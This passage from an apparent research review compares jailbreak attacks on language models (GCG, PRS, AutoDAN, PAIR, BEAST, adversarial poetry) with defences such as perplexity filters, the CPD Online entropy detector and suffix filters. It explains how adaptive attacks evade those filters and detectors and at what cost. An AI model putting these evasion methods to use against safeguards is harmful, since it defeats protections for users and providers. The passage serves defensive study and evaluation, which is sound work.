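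The researchers chose a threshold of 38,276 because 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text scored below it. The filter also let through 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of 27,630 instructions. With windows of eight tokens, it stopped all 95 GCG suffixes in a test set.

The limit is very lenient. The researchers split the text with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000, and the filter blocks only text whose perplexity under the pair counts is even higher.

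Counting longer sequences made the filter worse. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs, so a trillion tokens of text contain each pair about 1,000 times on average. But there are 33 trillion possible triples, so most of them cannot occur in that text, and ordinary text contains many triples that are missing from the table.

The low rate of false alarms in English does not hold for every language. The researchers translated 300 test requests into other languages, and the filter blocked 69% of them in Finnish, 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with one request in English. It blocked at most 1% in Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how much words change form in each language, but this does not explain the result for Russian, whose words also change form a lot. How the tokenizer splits non-Latin scripts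 may matter more.

### The five attacks

All five attacks try to get a model to answer a harmful request:

- GCG, described above, uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix.
- PRS (prompt and random search) puts the request into a hand-written template, adds a 25-token suffix, and keeps random changes to the suffix that make a compliant opening more likely.
- AutoDAN takes a hand-written jailbreak, has a language model produce variants, and breeds the best of them by exchanging sentences and replacing words.
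- BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time from tokens that the target model itself considers likely, keeping the 15 most promising versions at each step.
- PAIR has an attacker model rewrite the request after seeing the target's reply and a score from a judge model.

The researchers adapted the attacks to the filter by making each one discard candidates that the filter would block. They also limited PRS to the 100,000 most common token pairs when it proposed changes.

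The targets were ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each ran with the safety instructions Meta wrote for Llama 2, and each attack had to work in a single message. The table shows the share of 300 requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
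| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 0.09 for the original GCG attack under the filter, but the ten individual rates average 0.009.)

Adapting PRS recovered nearly all of its success against the filter, which would have looked like a complete defence in a test with only the original attacks. The filter made little difference to PAIR and BEAST, whose prompts already consisted of fairly common pairs.

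Success rates differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The adapted GCG succeeded on 60% of requests on Vicuna-13B, a model with little safety training, but on 8% or fewer on three of the four Llama 3 models and none on the smallest of them. AutoDAN did better than GCG on four of the ten models. PRS was the only attack that did well on almost every model, although it succeeded on only 45% of requests on Gemma-7B, which often started to comply and then refused.

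Very low success rates may result from the judge model's mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that the judge had counted 4% of the failures as successes and missed 18% of the successes. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on the main test, an attack that never works would still appear to succeed on about 12 of 300 requests. The differences between attacks with success rates of 2% to 5% therefore mean very little.

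### What the filter does to computation

The researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a processor performs. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and computing gradients adds about twice that number. The total includes any attacker or judge model the attack uses. Unlike running time, it does not depend on the hardware.

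For PRS against Llama 2 7B, they compared their filter with an older kind that uses the target model to compute windowed perplexity. They used 50 requests and set both filters to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. The last column converts the operations into dollars, assuming a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Filter | Requests broken | Median FLOPs per request | Assumed cost |
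|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 50 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | $0.19 |
| Token pairs | 31 of 50 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | $0.29 |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 | 31 of 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | $1.30 |

The token-pair filter increased computation by half, and the older filter increased it almost sevenfold. They differ mainly because an attacker can look up token pairs in a table with almost no computation, but has to run Llama 2 to check whether a candidate passes the older filter. Llama 2 7B was also the model on which the token-pair filter reduced PRS's success most.

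The two filters let through the same number of attacks. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the older one gives a false sense of security, because it makes successful attacks harder to find without making them rarer. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that making attacks expensive can protect a system, just as making them fail can, if the expense deters realistic attackers. Both arguments are sound, but the expense here is too small to deter many people. Even the 15 minutes that Inie and colleagues' hobbyists needed for a quick attack would cost $5 at $20 an hour.

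A stricter limit would hurt the attacker more. With the token-pair filter set to pass only 95% of ordinary text, PRS succeeded on fewer than 25% of the same kind of requests on Llama 2 7B. But a prompt contains many windows, and a single failing window blocks the whole prompt, so this filter could block well over 5% of ordinary prompts.

A stricter limit also helps explain why the Maryland group's adaptive attack had so little success against a windowed filter in 2023. That filter wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, compared with 0.1% for this one. The group's search also had to trade compliance against predictability, whereas the adapted PRS treats the limit as a condition to meet and does not reward predictability beyond it.

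The median perplexity of PRS's suffixes on Llama 2 7B, measured with token pairs, fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit. Their perplexity according to Llama 2 fell from 784,487 to 56,338. The new suffixes contain recognisable English words but make no sense as sentences, and most would fail the older filter, which has a limit of 5,000. The modest rise in computation was enough to pass a lenient filter, but it did not produce fluent attacks.

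### Why token search did better

GCG and PRS get much more detailed information from the target than PAIR. They can measure whether each token change makes a compliant opening slightly more likely, even if the model would still refuse. PAIR receives a reply and a score, and a refusal contains little information its attacker model can use. GCG tested up to 256,000 candidates per request and PRS up to 100,000, while PAIR was allowed 60 prompts, in 20 conversations of three rounds each.

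These budgets also differed in computation. Each attack had its own stopping rule, and PAIR might have done better with more rounds. The result therefore applies to the attacks in roughly their usual settings, and does not show that token search would do better with equal computation.

The filter also left token search many suffixes to choose from. It checks only whether neighbouring tokens are plausible together, so a suffix can change subject at every word and still pass. Sequences of common pairs far outnumber sensible sentences, and the search can use any of them.

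Safety training may also prepare models better for natural-language attacks than for other attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on natural-language attacks. The extra training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the comparison involves only one pair of models and GCG had only ten steps per request.

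The ten targets included the two smaller Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which may have put PAIR at a further disadvantage. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that these three models resisted attacks by language models unusually well for their ability. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, had already acknowledged that PAIR struggled with Llama 2 and might need more manual work there.

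### The human part of the strongest attack

Much of PRS's strength comes from a template that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion designed by hand in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). The template consists of a set of rules for the model to follow, a space for the request and a space for the suffix. The researchers adjusted the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo until the template alone got the model to comply with all 50 of their test requests, according to a GPT-4 judge.

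Other models took more work to attack. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the researchers added the random search, starting it from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. GPT-4o required a customised template, and a model trained to resist GCG required a template with a worked example. The researchers adapted the attack to each model but not to each request, so the human work is needed only when setting up the attack for a new model.

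PRS is therefore a hybrid attack. Both PRS and GCG add a machine-made suffix, but only PRS also uses a human-written template, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the template might contribute. The adapted PRS succeeded on 82% of requests and the adapted GCG on 24%. The two attacks also use different search methods and starting points, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the template alone. Isolating that effect would require running the same search with and without the template.

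*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is also a hybrid. It starts from a well-known hand-written jailbreak because this narrows the search to a region where attacks already work. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this starting point can matter more than the search. AutoDAN's initial prompts already had very high success on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which left little room for improvement. On every model in that study, sampling more replies to a prompt was a more efficient way to get harmful answers than continuing AutoDAN's search.

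PAIR relies less on human writing, but its attacker model still follows instructions that people wrote, including examples of known tricks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BEAST, mentions the hand-written material in both AutoDAN and PAIR but still classes them as fully automated. By a stricter definition, only GCG and BEAST qualify as fully automated, and with the filter in place they succeeded on 24% and 10% of requests, respectively.

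FLOPs do not measure this human work. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack requiring no computation, and that PRS and AutoDAN require more than their FLOP counts show because they use prepared prompts and suffixes. They argue that such material has limited value because developers are likely to train new models to resist it. That may be true of a published template, but an attacker can keep a new one private.

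The comparison does not include a purely hand-written attack. Such an attack would have used no computation, and the filter probably would not have hindered it. The perplexity detector that Pratap and colleagues audited missed all 346 successful jailbreaks in their test.

*Risk Under Pressure* comes closest to filling this gap, though it used no filter. It measured how much computation three attacks needed to succeed on half the requests in a test set. On Qwen2.5-7B, trying ready-made templates at random took an average of 23 trillion operations per request, PAIR took 39 trillion and GCG took 400 trillion. On a model a fifteenth of the size, GCG needed only a twentieth as much computation, while the templates still needed about a third. Larger models thus made token search require much more computation but gave little protection against templates. This measure also leaves out the human work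 of writing the templates.

### A comparison of operating costs

A small Brazilian study from 2026 also suggests that human-written starting points save money. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 18 harmful requests and 500 iterations for each.

AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to increase the model's attention to the suffix. GPTFuzzer starts with 25 human-written jailbreak templates and has a language model rephrase, extend, shorten or combine them. PAPILLON works similarly but starts with no templates, and its language model writes a role-play or other setting for each request.

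| Attack | Requests broken | Running time | Fees for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | none |

GPTFuzzer's fees are 3 cents per success, compared with 68 cents for PAPILLON. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processor that ran the target model. At $2 an hour for the processor, each success would cost about $0.45 with GPTFuzzer, $3.57 with PAPILLON and $12.86 with AttnGCG. If the target ran on a commercial service, the attacker would instead pay for queries. GPTFuzzer made 9,000 queries and PAPILLON made 6,600.

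Martignago and colleagues give two reasons for GPTFuzzer's advantage. Some of its 25 templates may already have worked on this target with little change. It also tries each new template on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON generates a new prompt for each request. The second reason does not depend on who wrote the templates, so the study does not show how much the 25 templates helped. The PAPILLON paper had reported that PAPILLON outperformed GPTFuzzer, in tests that included older models.

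The researchers warn that 18 requests are too few for a reliable ranking, but chance alone is unlikely to explain GPTFuzzer's lead. If GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON were equally good, a gap as large as 15 to 4 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. PAPILLON's lead over AttnGCG is much less certain, because a gap as large as 4 to 1 would occur about a third of the time between equally good attacks.

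A bigger problem is that the attacks had unequal chances to succeed. For GPTFuzzer, the final judge could examine every reply that the attack's own classifier had marked as successful, and one confirmed reply counted as a success. For AttnGCG, the judge examined only one reply per request. This mismatch, of a kind Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, makes GPTFuzzer look better by an unknown amount. Nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand.

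GPT-3.5 Turbo, the commercial model that PAPILLON used to write attacks, sometimes refused to rephrase a harmful request, which wasted part of PAPILLON's budget. The newer GPT-4o mini refused much more often, so the researchers went back to the older model.

### Stronger attackers since 2025

Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, to write the model-generated attacks in their test. Panfilov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that test, tried more than 600 combinations of attacker and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on a general knowledge test, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. PAIR's 13% therefore likely understates what the method can do with a current attacker model.

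*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models attacked other models over several turns, with an overall success rate of 97%. Targets, judges and rules differed from those in the 2025 test, where every attack had to fit in one message, so comparing the two rates does not show how much of the improvement came from better attackers.

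Token search has improved too. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents redesigned the search algorithms, and the new versions outperformed more than 30 earlier methods with the same amount of computation. The 2025 ranking may still hold, but both sides of the comparison have improved since then.

Small open models are also an imperfect guide to large commercial ones. Boreiko and colleagues made suffixes for Llama 2 7B and tried them on larger models, including three versions of GPT. Many worked, though least often on Llama 3.1 405B, which had extensive safety training. They worked more often on another model built from the same base without such training. A model's training can therefore matter more than its size. The experiment did not include the models of late 2026.

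Newer methods also produce much more natural text than the adapted PRS. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes a token-level attack whose prompts had an average perplexity of 78, as computed by the target model, Llama 3 8B. The study's filter for that model blocked prompts with a perplexity above 378, a limit strict enough to block a tenth of ordinary chat requests. The attack took about 16 minutes on Llama 3 8B, and between 5 and 37 minutes across all four targets tested.

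Fluency can also come from the model that writes the attack, without searching for text that passes a filter. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing only from left to right. Given the start of a harmful answer, the model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. The resulting prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary ones.

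## Detecting machine-made attacks that read naturally

A fluent suffix can keep the perplexity of a whole prompt at an ordinary level, but the prompt still has a point where the request ends and the suffix begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents CPD Online (for change-point detection), a detector that tries to find that point. It takes one measurement per token and raises an alarm when the measurements shift and stay shifted.

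### How CPD Online works

CPD Online measures the model's uncertainty before each token of the prompt, using the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats; with 20 equally likely tokens, it is 3.0. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token before it appears, whereas loss depends on how improbable the actual token was.

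Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that ordinary requests have about the same entropy as the system prompt, the fixed instructions a developer puts before every conversation. Machine-made suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high. A plausible reason is that a search for fluent text needs positions where many tokens would fit, so that it can pick one that helps the attack without making the text odd.

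The detector works as follows:

1. Take the entropy at each token of the system prompt. The median is the baseline, and the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.4826, is the scale. (The multiplier makes the scale comparable to a standard deviation.)
2. For each token of the user's message, subtract the baseline from the entropy and divide by the scale. Call the result Z.
3. Add Z to a running total W, but reset W to zero whenever it would become negative. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, for cumulative sum.
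4. Raise an alarm if W reaches a limit h.
5. Estimate that the suffix starts just after the last token at which W was zero.

This invented example uses a baseline of 2.0 nats, a scale of 0.5 and a limit of 5. Tokens 1 to 6 are the request and tokens 7 to 12 are the suffix.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.25 | 1.60 | 2.75 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
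| Z | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| W | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at token 12 because the suffix's departures add up, while those in the request cancel out. No single token in the suffix is extreme, and the largest upward departure is in the request, at token 3. The running sum is last at zero at token 6, which correctly places the start of the suffix at token 7.

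Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a much higher limit, h = 43.9, to illustrate the method for Llama 2 7B. A suffix with the same average departure as the one in the example, about 0.93, would need about 47 tokens to reach it. A 20-token suffix would need an average departure of 2.2. They give no average delay in tokens, but their plots show W rising abruptly after the start of a GCG suffix and gradually after a fluent one. A short, fluent suffix may therefore end before W reaches the limit. If W does reach it, the delay does little harm, because a model reads the whole prompt before it answers.

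### How well it detects fluent suffixes

The test used 1,012 harmful requests with machine-made suffixes. GCG supplied 200 of them and BEAST 100, both described above. Another 312 came from AdvPrompter, a small language model trained to write suffixes, and 200 from AutoDAN, an algorithm that writes a suffix from left to right and favours readable tokens. The last 200 came from a version of the other AutoDAN, which combines and alters hand-written jailbreaks to make new variants.

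The researchers chose 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them from a multilingual set of questions. They selected these to match the perplexities of the three more fluent token-by-token attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity could not distinguish the harmless prompts from the attacks. They compared CPD Online with windowed perplexity filters, using the window length that worked best for each model.

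The table gives F1 and AUROC. F1 is 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP), which weights missed attacks (FN) and false alarms (FP) equally. On this balanced set, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. AUROC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score from the filter than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Windowed filter, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | Windowed filter, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC |
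|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online did better on most models, though only slightly on some. It also located the suffix more accurately. On Llama 2 7B, none of its alarms on attack prompts came before the suffix began, whereas the windowed filters often flagged a window that straddled the start of the suffix.

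The improvement comes from accumulating evidence across tokens, not from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the same CUSUM on each token's loss instead of its entropy, F1 on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Checking single tokens gave 0.73 with loss and 0.70 with entropy. Fluent suffixes therefore still have a detectable effect on the loss, but averaging over a whole prompt or a fixed window obscures it. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

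The false positive rates are high. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, with 724 attacks from three of the families, CPD Online caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. When the researchers used harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, CPD Online's false positive rate fell to 18%, while the windowed filter flagged nearly everything. Even at an 18% false positive rate, a million prompts containing 100 attacks would produce about 180,000 false alarms and 84 correct ones.

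That overstates the problem for ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts were unusually hard to tell from attacks. The researchers also used the limit that maximised F1 on a roughly balanced sample, which allows many more false alarms than a real service could tolerate. A detection rate at 0.1% false positives would be more useful, but they do not tabulate one. They also matched the two groups on perplexity but not on length. W has more chances to rise in a long prompt, so a difference in length could have helped or hurt the detector.

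CPD Online also performs worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the limit without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the best windowed perplexity filter. Much of the fall occurs because each family has far fewer attacks than there are harmless prompts, which gives false alarms more weight, but CPD Online also lost its advantage over windowed perplexity. None of the attacks was designed to evade CPD Online. The researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could search for suffixes that barely change the entropy, and Boreiko and colleagues' results with PRS show how much success such an adaptation can recover.

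Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose using the detector to choose which prompts to check further. It uses only probabilities that the model already computes, so a provider can run it with almost no extra computation, but an outsider who sees only the model's text cannot run it. They tested it as a first filter for Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that takes about half a second per prompt, on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. The filter cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42%. The combination caught 82% of attacks, compared with 85% for Llama Guard alone, and a slightly larger share of its alarms were correct. The harmless prompts again had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, a condition in which CPD Online works best, so the saving could be smaller on other sets of prompts.

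### Labelling or deleting the suffix

Two other methods are also designed to separate the suffix from the request, but their tests used only unreadable suffixes. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) labels every token as ordinary or adversarial by finding the labelling with the lowest total score. An ordinary token adds its loss under GPT-2 to the score, and an adversarial token adds the loss it would have if every printable token were equally likely. Each change of label adds a further 20 nats, and each adversarial label subtracts 1.

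The penalty for changing labels stops the method from flagging a single rare word. If there are 30,000 printable tokens, each adversarial label adds 10.3 nats, or 9.3 after the discount. Labeling a name in the middle of a sentence as adversarial, when its loss is 15 nats, would reduce the total by 5.7 nats, but the two label changes would add 40. For a 20-token suffix at the end of a prompt, with a loss of 11 nats per token, the adversarial label would reduce the total by 34 nats and the single label change would add 20, so the algorithm would label the suffix adversarial.

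This method would never label a fluent suffix with a loss of 4 nats per token, however long the suffix was, because it only detects tokens that are about as improbable as random ones. CPD Online can add up small departures over many tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 similar requests without them. It classified all 214 correctly and found 98% of the adversarial tokens, using the smallest version of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. With only 107 clean requests, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3%. The requests were also all plain English instructions. When they presented the method again at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they still described adversarial prompts as having very high perplexity at each token.

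*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) used a trained classifier instead. One small model splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and another labels each segment. The filter deletes the adversarial segments and passes the rest to the target model, which must then refuse the request that remains. The training and test data combined ordinary instructions with about 419,000 suffixes produced by GCG and by AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write similar ones.

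The researchers tried 20 suffixes on each harmful request and counted the request as broken if any suffix worked.

| Target and attack | Requests broken, no filter | Requests broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The main reported figure of under 4% doesn't hold for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter deleted the gibberish but left two ordinary English words from the suffix, which were enough for the attack to succeed. The filter did help against attacks that repeat part of the prompt to lower its perplexity. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, it reduced the success of two such attacks from about 80% to between 16% and 18%.

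To check whether the filter harmed ordinary use, Khachaturov and Mullins measured accuracy on standard tests, which changed by −5.1% to +0.8%. They call the effect minimal, but a 5% loss on a common-sense test is not trivial for a filter that should leave harmless text alone.

### Attacks with no seam

All these methods look for text that differs from its surroundings or from ordinary writing, regardless of whether the request is harmful. Hu and colleagues used harmful requests without suffixes as their examples of harmless text. Their method gave one such request, for a plan to steal from a charity, a 99.997% chance of containing no adversarial text, which is correct by the method's own standard.

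CPD Online compares the user's message with the system prompt, so it doesn't strictly need a change partway through the message. Any text that keeps the model unusually uncertain from the first word could trigger it, whether harmful or not. But a jailbreak that a person writes as one continuous scenario has no suffix to find, and none of the three groups tested its method on hand-written jailbreaks. Khachaturov and Mullins warn that their method might miss them.

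The closest evidence comes from Pratap and colleagues, who tested two related defences on the public jailbreaks that had passed their perplexity filter. One, Erase-and-Check, deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time with this defence and 13.3% without it. Deleting a tenth, three tenths or half of the prompt made no difference. This result partly follows from how the researchers defined these jailbreaks, as prompts with no short part whose removal would make them fail.

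Their other test used the same running total as CPD Online, but applied it to a harmfulness score for each turn of a four-turn conversation. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded. The attacks split a forbidden request into turns that each looked harmless, so the total rose little.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated white-box attack that rewords the request itself and appends nothing. On Vicuna-13B, a strict windowed perplexity filter reduced the attack's success rate only from 75% to 67%.

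Some newer detectors examine the model's response instead of the prompt. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that models are less confident about the first token of their answer to a jailbreak than to a harmless prompt. It attributes this partly to suffixes drawing the model's attention away from the request, which would not apply to a prompt without a suffix. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, measure uncertainty over the first few tokens of the answer. They make no assumption about how the attack was written, so this kind of method could in principle catch one that reads naturally.

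### Low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship

Language models tend to choose probable words, so attacks they write might be more predictable than human writing. Detectors of AI-written text rely on a version of this idea. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that small rewordings of a machine-written passage usually make it less probable to the model that wrote it, while rewordings of human text show no such pattern. DetectGPT, an early detector, tests for this by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies.

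The available measurements don't show that model-written attacks are unusually predictable. Mura and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP, a branching version of PAIR. They set a ten-token windowed filter to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts.

| Target | PAIR, no filter | PAIR, with filter | TAP, no filter | TAP, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66.0% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 56.6% | 18.9% | 69.8% | 20.1% |

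Most of the successful prompts contained at least one window of text that was too improbable to pass the filter. Boreiko and colleagues' more lenient filter had made no difference to PAIR. Length probably explains part of the result, since these prompts were about six to seven times as long as the original requests and so contained many more windows. The test did not include attacks written by people, so it can't show whether human-written prompts of the same length contain fewer improbable windows.

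Text from a trained attacker can also be hard to tell from other machine text. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied answers that a model wrote under instructions optimised to win high marks from AI judges. Its detection tests flagged 14% of these answers as attacked, and 12% of the same model's normal answers.

Detectors of AI-written text are also easy to mislead. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that editing, paraphrasing and similar changes lowered the performance of the detectors of the time by 35% on average. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) notes that detectors also perform substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025), the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B did no better than chance at telling human from machine writing, even after seeing 16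 examples.

Even a perfect detector of machine authorship would be a poor detector of attacks, because many people use AI to write harmless prompts. Suppose a million prompts include 100 attacks, and AI wrote half of the attacks and a fifth of the harmless prompts. The detector would flag 50 attacks and about 200,000 harmless prompts, and would miss the 50 attacks that people wrote. The timing and number of attempts may be better evidence that a program is making them, since neither depends on how the text reads.

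## Harmful requests as poems, written by people and by a model

A jailbreak can also disguise the whole request, for instance as a poem. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested hand-written and machine-written poems on 25 models from nine companies. Their 20 hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and 1,200 poems written by a language model succeeded 43% of the time. One of the researchers, Federico Pierucci, inferred that people are apparently still better at writing poetry, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). However, the two sets contained different requests, which may explain much of the gap.

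### How the test worked

Researchers at Icaro Lab, an Italian group, wrote the 20 poems themselves without help from a specialist author. Each poem, in English or Italian, describes a short metaphorical scene and ends with one explicit instruction. The requests are for help with cyberattacks, manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or AI systems escaping human control.

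The other 1,200 requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, turned each one into an English poem in a single step, following fixed instructions and using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded fewer than 1% of the results, for straying from the original subject. Because of the five examples, the converted poems are a hybrid attack, and the 43% partly reflects human writing.

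Each model received each prompt once, with the provider's default safety settings. The success rate is the share of replies that at least two of three open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) judged unsafe. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave instructions or technical details for causing harm, or if the model merely engaged willingly with a harmful request. Five people labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies to the AILuminate prompts and poems. The researchers report strong agreement between these people and the judge models but give no figure.

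Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, argues that using models both to write the poems and to judge the replies is circular. DeepSeek-R1 wrote poems, judged replies and was also a target. Queiroz also objects that outsiders cannot check the poems, which the researchers withheld for safety reasons.

Judging errors probably don't explain the large difference in success rates between verse and prose. The judges marked only 8.1% of replies to the original AILuminate requests as unsafe, so they cannot have wrongly flagged many harmless replies to prose. They may have made more mistakes with replies to poems, since a model can answer a metaphor with a metaphor. The researchers call their success rates a likely lower bound, but they cite evidence that judge models flag too many replies, which would make the rates too high.

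### Results by model

The table shows success rates for nine of the 25 models. The prose column gives the rates for the original AILuminate requests, which are the baseline for the converted poems. The hand-written poems have no reported prose baseline.

| Model | AILuminate, prose | AILuminate, converted to verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
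| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Average of all 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

Converting the requests to verse made them about five times as successful on average. The headline figure of "up to 18 times" matches only the increase for Qwen3-Max. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, refusing the converted poems slightly more often than the prose.

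The smallest GPT-5 model gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of the converted poems, the middle one to 3.7% and the full model to 6.1%. The researchers suggest that small models may not understand the metaphors well enough to work out the request. A model must understand a hidden request to comply with it, so better understanding could make a model more vulnerable unless its safety training improves too.

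### Did people write better attacks?

The hand-written poems had the higher success rate on 24 of the 25 models. But every model received the same small set of 20 hand-written poems, so these results are not independent. Individual poems succeeded on between 24% and 84% of models. If the 20 were a random sample of what these writers could produce, the 95% confidence interval for their average success rate would be about 54% to 70%. Chance variation between poems therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but differences in subject could.

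The researchers matched their subjects to AILuminate's categories, which allows a rough comparison by subject:

| Subject | Number of hand-written poems | Success, hand-written | Success, converted requests in matching categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 7 | 53% | 45% |
| Manipulation | 3 | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | 78% | 48% |
| Loss of control over AI | 4 | 68% | No close match |

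(The poem counts come from the table of results. The paper's description of the set gives eight poems on weapons and three on loss of control.)

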